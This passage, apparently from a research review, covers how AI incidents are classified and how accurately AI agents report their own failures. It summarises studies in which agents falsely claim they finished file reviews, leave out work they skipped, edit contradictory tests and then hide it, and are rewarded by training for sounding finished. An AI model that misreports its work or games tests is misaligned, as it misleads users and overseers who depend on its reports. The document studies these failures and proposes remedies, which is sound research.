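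The three high scores are weaker evidence than they look. Even with 20 agreements out of 20, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. The score of 0.89 comes from 31 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00. The two studies with lower scores used more cases and more coders, and they published agreement separately for each question, so readers can see which questions coders disagreed on most.

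The kappa of 0.622 also needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with the other published figures. On average, each pair of the three coders chose the same primary category in 90% of runs. Kappa would be that low only if about 85% of their labels were in a single category, but the largest category has 38% of the final labels. The fourth coder did not overrule the others often enough to explain the difference, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. The figures for the individual categories do not have this problem.

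CSET has no comparable scores, but Hoffmann and Frase report that its coders disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm, and that they identified death most consistently. In one disputed case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress, and a news report is unlikely to settle the question.

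There is also some evidence that a repository and the researchers who use it can disagree. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* selected incidents that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethics cases. As a check, the researchers read 20 other reports, chosen at random, and found that 12 also met their own definitions. They judged that these cases repeated patterns they had already found, so their taxonomy's incident types may be reasonably complete. But anyone who used the repository's labels to count privacy and ethics incidents could miss many of them.

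### Why some scores are higher than others

The scores vary partly because the codebooks were developed differently. In the study of inference services, two people first coded about a fifth of the incidents with draft rules, then revised the rules after discussing their disagreements. Five engineers then coded about 31 incidents each, and the researchers calculated the 0.89 by labelling a sample of those again. A score obtained this late shows what a team can do after working out its rules together, and a newcomer with the same document might do worse.

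*Evaluation Blindness* offers some evidence against that worry. An outside engineer received only the definitions and the incident descriptions, with no examples or discussion, and matched the author on every case. But the descriptions sometimes stated the cause. In a borderline case about errors by Waymo's self-driving cars, both coders chose the same class because the description named a gap in the test data as the cause. Agreement in such cases shows that two people can find a stated cause and match it to a definition, which is much easier than working out an unstated cause.

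Usually, nobody has investigated the causes of AI incidents in public databases. Pittaras and McGregor contrast this with aviation, where mandatory incident reports have long come with analysts' findings. GMF's coders mostly have to infer technical causes from press coverage. In the first 41 incidents, they marked 51% of their labels "potential". They also recorded an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident, compared with 1.2 goals, presumably because several explanations fitted the few facts they had.

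Agreement can be high even when facts are missing. CSET's coders can answer "maybe" to many questions. According to the codebook, they will probably lack the information to describe a system's technical methods and should then write "unclear". Two coders who both write "unclear" agree perfectly without having learned anything about the system. A high agreement score on such a field may therefore mean only that the coders all read the same uninformative article. Studies should report how often coders chose "unclear" or "maybe" and how well they agreed on the remaining cases.

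GMF's procedure could raise agreement artificially in another way. After identifying a system's goal, a coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses their labels as a guide to the likely methods and causes. This is sensible when the news report gives little detail, but two coders who consult the same labels are no longer independent. If the first person to code a translation failure guessed wrong, for example, later coders may repeat the mistake.

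Overlapping categories are the main problem in the transcripts that Luan and colleagues studied. The final labels assign an average of 2.8 of the four categories to each run. A single mistake can break an instruction, contradict the agent's plan and leave an error unresolved, so all three labels may be right. The coders agreed least on "repeated or stalled progress", with a kappa of 0.374. They had to decide when repetition counts as failure, since an agent that clicks the same button twice may be stuck or sensibly retrying after a slow page load. This label matters because the behaviour is common. Step repetition was the most frequent failure mode in the list published in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, at 15.7%.

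Agreement also depends on the **number of labels** compared per case. Luan's three coders all chose the same primary category in 459 of the 536 runs, but exactly the same set of categories in only 280. A study should report both figures, because a single label hides disagreement about what else went wrong, while requiring an exact match on several labels counts a trivial difference as much as a complete one.

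The lowest score in the study by Sun and colleagues, 0.398, was for the question of whether every claim in a conversation could be traced to information that one of the agents actually had. In one conversation about a street map, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its own grid and reported walls where there were none. A coder could detect this only by comparing the coordinates with the original map. Missing one such error changes the answer from "no" to "yes", and the conversations contain many values to check. Sun and colleagues attribute the low score to this sensitivity. Agreement was low for every pair of experts, with kappas ranging from 0.306 to 0.494.

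That is more a problem of attention than of interpretation. As with the file reads, the record contains the correct answer, and a program that compared each stated coordinate with the map might have found it more reliably than four experts did.

### Whether adjudication and stricter rules solve the problem

A common reply to low agreement scores is that they measure only the first round of coding. If someone reviews the disagreements and the team tightens its rules, the final labels may be reliable even though the initial ones were not.

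*Repair or Resample?*, by Luan and colleagues, reports in unusual detail how the fourth coder's decisions compared with those of the other three. A complete annotation consisted of the set of categories, the primary category, and the point in the transcript where the failure began.

| Three independent coders | Runs | What the fourth coder decided |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same annotation | 210 | Kept it in 187, changed it in 23 |
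| Two agreed | 214 | Sided with the two in 124 and with the one in 48, wrote a new annotation in 42 |
| All differed | 112 | Chose one of the three in 77, wrote a new annotation in 35 |

In 100 runs, or 19%, the final annotation matched none of the three originals. The fourth coder removed the label for violating a task constraint from 16 runs where all three coders had assigned it. They also added 123 labels that none of the three had proposed, 86 of them for repeated or stalled progress. The final annotations include that category in 288 runs, so three in ten of its labels rest on one person's judgement.

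The fourth coder may well have been right. Repetition is easy to miss in a long transcript, and someone reading with three sets of notes has an advantage over someone reading without them. But the study cannot show this, because only one person adjudicated each run. Testing whether adjudication produces reliable labels would require a second adjudicator to work independently from the same transcripts and notes. The adjudication step would be justified if the two agreed far more often than the original coders did; otherwise, the final labels would mostly reflect who adjudicated.

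Adjudication is still useful when a team needs one answer for each case. The fourth coder had to give reasons and evidence, so others can challenge the decision. But anyone who uses the final labels should treat them as one well-informed opinion, and should not quote the first three coders' agreement as though it applied to them.

Stricter rules are a better response to disagreement because they can remove the ambiguity that caused it. To address the confusion over repetition, Luan and colleagues allowed coders to use the label only if the agent repeats an action after the transcript has shown that its plan cannot succeed. A first failed attempt, one justified retry, and a retry with new information don't count. This is a clear improvement on "repeated or stalled progress", although coders still have to decide when a plan has become hopeless. There was no second round of independent coding,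 so it is unknown how much the rule helps.

The study of inference services reports a kappa of 0.89 after the team revised the rules but gives none for the pilot, so we can't tell how much agreement improved. The best available account of coding over a longer period comes from CSET's experience. Paeth and colleagues report that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between coders but didn't eliminate it. They attribute some of the remaining variation to the coders' different cultural and personal backgrounds.

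In *The Collaboration Tax*, detailed instructions also failed to produce strong agreement on the hardest question. All four experts had the exact definitions, a list of borderline cases, worked examples from real transcripts and a reminder to judge each question separately, but their kappa was only 0.398. More rules would probably not help someone who has overlooked a detail such as a false coordinate on line 200.

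Dropping a distinction can sometimes reduce disagreement between analysts, though it loses some information. CSET separates tangible harms that occurred from those that might have occurred, but gave up doing so for intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the line is less clear there and that news reports often lack the detail to draw it. As a result, the field for intangible harm can't show how many people a discriminatory system actually harmed.

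Whether stricter rules are worth writing depends on why the coders disagreed. A rule can settle a question of definition, such as whether a scraped elbow is an injury, but it can't supply a missing log. If coders overlook things in long transcripts, a software check or a shorter extract will probably help more than a rule. A team can easily find out by asking both coders, before they discuss a case, to mark the passage that decided their label. If they marked the same passage, they probably disagree about the definition, but if they marked different ones, somebody may have missed something.

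### Cost and coverage

Human coding is slow even when the coders work only from public reports. CSET developed its taxonomy and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, according to the notes to a public repository it opened in 2023. That is about 12 incidents a month, with two coders on each plus the reviews. Hoffmann and Frase thank five coders by name. Over roughly the second half of that period, the AI Incident Database grew by around 15 incidents a month, from about 540 to more than 750. At that pace, CSET could not have kept up with new incidents or cleared the backlog.

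Other teams have worked faster on narrower tasks. Two researchers coded the 202 incidents in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* in about six weeks. GMF needs coders who are harder to find. Pittaras and McGregor used machine-learning engineers and safety researchers at PhD level for the first 41 incidents. They cite the high cost of technical coding as a reason to start with rougher labels from a larger crowd and improve them later. Luan's team made 2,144 separate annotations of agent transcripts to produce final labels for 536 runs, and a company with a busy agent could generate that many runs in a day.

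Coverage is therefore patchy. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels, out of more than 750 in the database. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues reported that none of the database's taxonomies covered every incident. CSET has stopped coding, so its coders never reached the many agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, such as the deletion of a live database on Replit. A chart of CSET's labels describes a sample of older incidents, and its proportions may not hold for the whole database or for more recent failures.

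CSET's coding does not cover severity or the number of people affected, which Hoffmann and Frase left for a later version of their framework, though coders do record deaths and injuries. They also warn that the database probably contains too few failures from before deployment, since developers rarely publicise them, and that more than 99% of its reports were in English. Coding more of the database would not fix either problem, because the missing incidents are not in it.

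Research teams increasingly have people label a sample and leave the rest to a language model. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a model to apply MIT's taxonomies to every report in the AI Incident Database. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to incidents, 4.4% of the 6,893 that a model had classified. Labelling a sample takes far less work than labelling every record, but the sample has to include enough of the rare and difficult cases.

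## The system's own account: how accurate it is and how to ask for it

Human analysts cannot read every run, but an agent can describe each of its own. These self-reports can take four forms. A status field is a single value, such as "success" or "fail", that the agent writes for another program to read. An error category is a choice from a fixed list, such as "tool failure" or "incomplete work". The closing message is the agent's prose description, written for the user, of what it did. The fourth form is the agent's answer to a follow-up question, such as "Did you open every file?"

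A status field is easy to process, but it can be worthless. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined runs from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they still wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of their 1,879 failed runs with a status. The models were old, such as GPT-4o. A newer model might be more accurate, but it might not help where the agent's design produces the same status every time.

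Closing messages from newer models were somewhat more accurate in the same study. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, nearly half of the failed runs ended with a false claim of success. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% did. Advani had only one set of tasks with this kind of checking, so it may not explain the lower rate.

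Error categories are the least tested form of account. No study discussed here has an agent categorise a failure it has just had. The nearest evidence is from *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour, such as what they do when a user's requirements conflict. The answers matched the models' most common behaviour in recorded tasks on 50.9% of the questions, against 33.3% for random guessing. An agent with its own transcript in view may do better, since it would not have to generalise about runs it cannot see.

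### What only the system can report

An outsider with the whole transcript can count file reads as well as the agent can, but will have more trouble telling why the agent skipped some files, how closely it read the others, and which conclusions rest on a quick search. The agent's written reasoning may explain this, but outsiders do not always get it. Ozer and Nti (2026) received only summaries of the reasoning from GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*.

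A good self-report can reveal the agent's plan. In one run from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 had to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. It reported reading about 100 of the 221 files in full, chosen because they handled money or access rights, and searching the rest for four kinds of mistake. The transcript supports this account, since all 54 files whose contents the agent never saw were in the groups it said it had only searched.

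The agent's report listed the files it had skipped, so the release manager knew which ones still needed a proper reading. But the agent also missed two of the four serious defects, both in files it had read in full. It couldn't report those defects because it hadn't noticed them.

### Reports on unfinished reviews

That run is part of OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks that closely resemble the invented file review. Each agent had to audit a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, make the release decision, check 240 mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's work from 519 documents. Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In the prompts, the researchers asked agents to say how they had scoped the review and put no pressure on them to hide anything.

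A program checked the transcripts for the files each agent had opened. It used a lenient test, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result, including when a subagent (a second agent given part of the work) had read it. If any files were unopened, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of those files and decided whether the report falsely claimed a complete review, didn't mention the gap, or admitted it.

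Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those runs. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% and did not mention the unopened files in 27.5%. In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading them all in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but omitted that it had not opened 85 of them.

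| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of a complete review | Gap left out | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
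| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

In their incomplete runs, Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 misled the user about equally often, but Fable nearly always did so with a false statement and Grok mostly by omission. Asking directly about unopened files might change Grok's reports more than Fable's, because Grok would have to give some answer.

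Smyth and colleagues had the judging model repeat each verdict eight times, and it was unanimous in 91.1% of the incomplete runs, so the verdicts are stable, though not necessarily correct. Most of the disagreement was between "false claim" and "gap left out", which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. A bigger limitation is that the tasks were deliberately demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so we shouldn't expect agents to skip files in two-thirds of ordinary reviews.

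Each task contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42.0%. Those that admitted it missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. An admission is useful because the reader then knows the review is unfinished, but it isn't a sign that the review was good.

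Using subagents helped agents complete more reviews, but it didn't make their reports on incomplete reviews more accurate. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 when agents had to delegate, but the share of those reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183. Delegation also adds a new way for a report to go wrong, since the main agent may know only what its subagents told it. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can pass on such claims without verifying them.

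### False claims in real coding sessions

Benchmarks don't show how often coding agents misreport their work in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the agents' earlier actions. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of those, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

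This measure is broader than the one in OverclaimBench because it covers every claim about the work, not just claims about which files the agent read. It is also less certain, because one researcher labelled the reports and a second verified those labels, so the 37.24% has no independent agreement score.

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a different sample, made up of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Two researchers independently sorted the claims into 11 subtypes, which form four categories. The average kappa was 0.757, with a range of 0.655 to 0.934.

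| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but had pushed them to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed silent audio on one component without ruling out the others |
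| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version |

A claim can belong to more than one category. The shares cover only claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so 12.4% may understate how common hard-to-spot mistakes are, such as plausible but wrong explanations. An analyst should therefore treat an agent's account of what caused its failure as a hypothesis to test.

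In many of these cases the agent had done real work but drew a false, broader conclusion from the result. The 225 tests did pass, and the older version was healthy, so a reviewer who checked only those facts would accept both reports.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to check reports. Given a report and the record of the work, it lists the checkable claims and looks for evidence for each, guided by the four categories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful ones, while the simple request found 60%. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 91% were unfaithful, compared with 79% for the simple request. Its macro-F1, an average of its scores on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42%.

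Those figures measure agreement with labels from the team that designed the detector, so they may overstate its accuracy. Some of the remaining errors are pedantic. In one case, the detector flagged an agent for not confirming that a file existed, although the installation command normally creates that file. Still, the gap between the two methods suggests that a model checks reports much better when it has to go through them claim by claim.

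The largest body of evidence comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to an agent's action. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as an agent claiming that an upload had worked when the next message showed it had not. This figure is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

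Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of complaints per user message fell, but the share of complaints about inaccurate self-reporting grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward code that looks finished more than honest reports. Part of the rise may also come from a change in the mix of sessions. Command-line sessions, where these complaints are more common, make up more of the later data, and the rise is not statistically significant within command-line or code-editor sessions taken separately.

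Agents rarely corrected themselves in these sessions. Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution. The agent acted after the developer pushed back in 91.49% of them and corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. The true rate of self-correction is probably higher, because the data would not include mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained. In 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reporting episodes, Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the log.

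### Asking for evidence

A developer can change what the agent has to write. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, such as when an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Six models received the user's request and the error message, and replied under three sets of instructions. The baseline asked only for an accurate and helpful response. The second also told the model to disclose the limitation and not to claim anything it had not observed. The third, an "evidence contract", required four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

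| Share of responses | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The contract also worked more evenly across models. The false success rate ranged from 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3 with the transparency instruction, but no model exceeded 2% with the contract. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, rules and layout together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

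For the file review, an honest contract would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Incomplete: opened 28 of 40 files |
| Evidence | 28 successful file reads, listed by name; no serious defect found in those files |
| Limitation | 12 files not opened, also listed by name, including payment code; no conclusion about them |
| Next action | Open the 12 files, or have an engineer review them, before the release |

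With this in hand, the release manager would probably not have approved the software that day.

The gain may be smaller in practice, because most of the false claims came from tasks in which the user pushed for one. For the first three models tested, the baseline rate was 85.0% when the prompt forced a choice of answer. It was also high when the prompt encouraged the model to conceal the failure, but close to zero for neutral and urgent requests. The forced-choice tasks were a fifth of the benchmark but produced about 60% of those models' false successes. The contract may therefore help mainly when the prompt pushes the model towards a false claim.

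The annotators may also have recognised the contract by its layout, and Zhu and colleagues report no check by a second annotator. None of the tasks included a working tool, so an agent that wrote "incomplete" every time would have scored well. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether the contract keeps agents from reporting real successes.

### Errors the system missed and errors it left out

In all 100 of those tasks, the model could see the error message, but the file-review agent got no such message because nothing broke. It just stopped after 28 files. If it lost count, it could fill in the contract with "complete" and "40 files reviewed", and its account would be no more accurate than before.

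A system's report can be misleading because the system never detected an error or because it detected one and left it out. Better questions can bring out an omitted error, but finding an undetected one requires a fresh check of the work.

Most of the studies above cannot distinguish the two. OverclaimBench, Yang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Advani all compare what an agent reported with what happened. This comparison can show that a report is false, but not whether the agent's reasoning ever identified the problem. In OverclaimBench, the agent had access to the list of file reads, so it could have noticed the gap, but that doesn't prove it did. Zhu and colleagues get closer, because an explicit error message almost certainly gave their models the information.

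Ozer and Nti come closest, because they compared agents' reports with their written reasoning. They gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so a program that followed the specification would fail it. Five models cheated in 467 runs, either by editing the test or by changing the program to satisfy it. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, then judged the reasoning and the reports, and a finding counted only if both agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the five that cheated, so it judged some of its own runs, though the judges were not told which model had produced each run.

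The reasoning recognised the conflict in 454 of the 467 runs, or 97%, but only 142 reports, or 30%, explained it clearly. In 159 runs, or 34%, the reasoning recognised the conflict but the report omitted it or misrepresented the code. Most of the other reports described it only vaguely, for example as a "compatibility value".

The models differed widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised the conflict but did not disclose it in 98 of its 120 cheating runs. Kimi K3 never did this in its 83 cheating runs, and it explained the conflict clearly in 70 of them. The contradiction was hard to overlook in such small tasks, so the 97% does not show how often agents notice their failures in general.

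There is good evidence that AI systems often fail to report problems. In OverclaimBench, agents that had seen every line needed to identify a defect still failed to report it 16.8% of the time. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. Some runs approved it after restating the faulty step in its correct textbook form, apparently without detecting the difference. They also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. An instruction to disclose known problems would not have helped in these runs, because the model apparently hadn't noticed the error.

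Agents also tend to overestimate their success when asked to rate it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had just finished a set of tasks put its chance of success at 77%, but it had succeeded in only 22%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that eight models judged their results more accurately after the work than before it, but still generally overestimated how much they had completed. Long tasks may make this worse. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several models grew more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. A stated probability is a self-report, so these studies cannot rule out that the models reported more confidence than they had. Simple overconfidence seems more likely, because agents were also too optimistic before they started, when they had not yet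 done anything to hide.

No one has tested whether an evidence contract would reduce unnoticed failures. It might, if filling in the contract makes the agent go back to its records. An agent that has to list a file read next to each of 40 file names may discover that 12 reads are missing. A general request is not enough, since the OverclaimBench prompts already asked agents to describe the scope of their review. A list of files would not help with a defect that the agent has read and misunderstood.

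### Designing the form

Questions with countable answers are the most useful because someone can check the answers. "Which files did you not open?" is better than "Did you complete the review?", which encourages the system to say yes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* offers some support for asking critically, because adversarial prompting made the agents' estimates more realistic, though still too high.

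The form's status field should offer "partly complete" and "not checked" as well as "success" and "fail". Offering only the last two creates a forced choice, the condition that produced the most false claims in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The form should also record the cause separately from the description of what happened, with "unknown" as an option. The file-review agent can reliably report "incomplete work", but "ran out of computing budget" may be a guess.

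Telling the system that reporting a problem is acceptable also helps. Ozer and Nti added a sentence to their tasks that told agents to follow the specification, leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and said that this was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 runs that followed. The clear rule about which instruction took priority probably explains much of this result, but developers can easily include both the rule and the permission.

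Yang and colleagues recommend that whenever agents claim success, they state which version of the work the claim applies to, the conditions under which they checked it, what record supports it and what remains unverified. One agent in their study tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung. An accurate report would have given the test result and added that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program. The researchers also warn that if developers penalise only false claims, agents can avoid the penalty by reporting almost nothing, and the user loses track of work that was properly done.

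The form should not include a severity rating, since the harm comes later. The agent can report what is exposed, such as unread payment code, and someone who can find out about the losses can rate the severity.

Some fields should not depend on the agent. The software that runs the file reader already records every file opened, so it can fill in "28 of 40" itself. If the agent reports 40 in its closing message, the software can flag the contradiction before the release manager reads the message.

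## Why a system may misreport its failures, and training against it

A program can catch an agent that claims 40 file reads when the log shows 28, but the mismatch alone doesn't explain the false claim. Training may have rewarded reports that sounded finished, so the agent habitually writes them whatever happened. Or training may not have settled whether the model admits its failures, so versions trained in the same way may differ. The agent may also have recognised the failure and deliberately concealed it to avoid the consequences of admitting it. These causes can all produce the same false report, but they call for different remedies.

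### How training can reward a false report

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the task is to review 40 files, and the grader reads the closing report but doesn't check how many files the agent opened. An agent that stops after 28 files and writes "all 40 files reviewed" gets the same score as one that reviews all 40. An honest report of "28 of 40" may score lower than both because it describes an unfinished job. Over thousands of tasks, the agent can learn to report that it finished even when it didn't.

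This would explain why Smyth and colleagues found so many false claims in OverclaimBench without putting any pressure on the agents. They also checked that each model could hold all of a task's files in its working memory, so a lack of room doesn't explain the skipped files. But the benchmark doesn't measure how agents came to report what they did, so it supports the habit explanation only indirectly.

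Training can discourage a model from admitting failure even when the grader can't be fooled. For example, suppose a model makes eight attempts at an arithmetic puzzle with an exact checker. Three are right (score 1) and five are wrong (score 0), so the average score is 0.375. In one common training method, each attempt's credit is its score minus that average, so a right attempt gets +0.625 and a wrong one gets −0.375. That credit applies to every word in the attempt, including words that didn't affect the result.

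If three of the wrong attempts end with an admission of failure, the admissions receive a total of 3 × −0.375 = −1.125. Their total can never be positive, because a right answer has no failure to admit. A confident closing sentence in the other five attempts, three right and two wrong, receives 3 × 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = +1.125, even though the checker evaluates neither kind of sentence.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 517 groups of attempts and found that the credit counted against the admission in every one. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, shielding the admission from blame raised the share of failures that the model admitted by 0.19 on average. But the effect was not strong enough to eliminate admissions. In the main experiment, the average share fell only from 0.677 to 0.628 over training, and half of the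 runs ended with a higher share than they started with.

Changing what a model believes about its grader can test the habit explanation, because a mere habit should stay the same. *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro tries to get credit without doing a task as intended depends on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success earns points. Habit therefore does not fully explain that model's cheating, though the result concerns how it does tasks rather than how it reports on them.

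### Admissions that training leaves to chance

Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can fail to determine whether a model is honest about its failures. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had already learned from examples to report failed attempts. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning for 300 steps, rewarding only correct solutions, and repeated the whole process 20 times with different random seeds.

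The 20 models were about equally good at the puzzle, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems. But the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The rest of the time they either ended without comment or presented a wrong answer as correct. The pattern recurred when the researchers changed the model, the source of randomness or the way they elicited reports:

| Experiment | Solve rate | Share of failures admitted |
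|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 retrainings | 0.34–0.49 | 0.26–0.90 |
| OLMo-2-1B, 20 retrainings | 0.38–0.49 | 0.07–0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, same seed, six ways of splitting the computation | 0.33–0.46 | 0.19–0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, asked in the prompt to report failures, eight retrainings | 0.30–0.62 | 0.06–0.63 |

In the third row, the researchers kept the random seed, the data and the training goal fixed, and changed only how the computer divided each batch of work. This would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order changes the rounding. Those tiny differences grew during training until one model reported 19% of its failures and another 85%. When the researchers repeated a run without changing the division, they got an identical result all five times.

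Even models that share the first half of their training can end up admitting failures at very different rates. Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training and continued from that state ten times, changing only the randomness in later attempts. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the continuations ended up admitting between 11% and 88% of failures, though most of the other tests showed much less spread.

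The same pattern appeared with a behavior unrelated to admissions. The researchers taught a model to include "Thanks for the question" in some replies, with no rule about when. After training, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A developer who wants reliable admissions should therefore probably train an explicit rule about when to make them, rather than rely on a general tendency to survive training.

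A model may also fail to disclose an error because it did not check its answer, or because it checked but never started a report. In the main Countdown setting, models nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but what they did next varied widely. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made admissions more frequent, but adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them more consistent. Small details of a reporting form's layout may therefore affect whether a model admits an error. These results do not show whether a silent model had recognised its mistake.

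To remedy this, Feng and colleagues propose reference anchoring, which adds a training penalty for drifting from the model's starting version, but only on attempts that fail and are in the right format. Across 20 pairs of runs, it cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089. Part of this reduction comes from slower learning, since the standard deviation without anchoring was 0.139 when the researchers compared models that had become equally good at the puzzle.

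Anchoring reduced the small model's performance on both tasks tested, by about eight percentage points on a shortest-path puzzle. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, showed no such trade-off. The standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09, the solve rate rose by about seven points, and false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%. This result comes from one model on one task, and the researchers don't conclude that large models can be anchored without losing performance. Anchoring also preserves existing behaviour and does not reward honesty, so a starting model that misreports its failures would presumably continue to do so.

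Anchoring a model to its starting point might also preserve the look of honest work after the behaviour has changed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a similar penalty for drifting from the starting model, in which a model learned to cheat while its written reasoning still described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This result may not carry over to Feng and colleagues' work, because they applied their penalty only to failed attempts and were measuring admissions.

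It is unknown how far these findings apply to commercial agents. Most of the models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and they solved short puzzles with checkable answers. Smaller experiments with other model families, including Gemma and Phi, did not show the same large spread. In the 7B and 32B experiments, ability also varied more between runs, so the variation in honesty was less distinctive. Still, AI companies routinely retrain their models, and a developer who has tested how often one version admits failure has little reason to assume the next will do so at the same rate.

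*Avalon-M1* (2026) tested larger groups of agents over the course of reinforcement learning, using scenarios in which they ought to alert a human, such as being asked to approve a product with a fire risk. The agents kept recognising the problems and refused to approve unsafe products, but their reporting to humans declined persistently in two of the three oversight scenarios. The paper suggests that this happened because training never rewarded contact with anyone outside the group, though its experiments do not isolate that cause.

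### Evidence of deliberate concealment

To show deliberate concealment, an investigator has to establish that the system recognised the failure, left it out of its report, and did so to avoid a consequence. Ozer and Nti established the recognition and the omission in a third of their cheating runs, but not the purpose.

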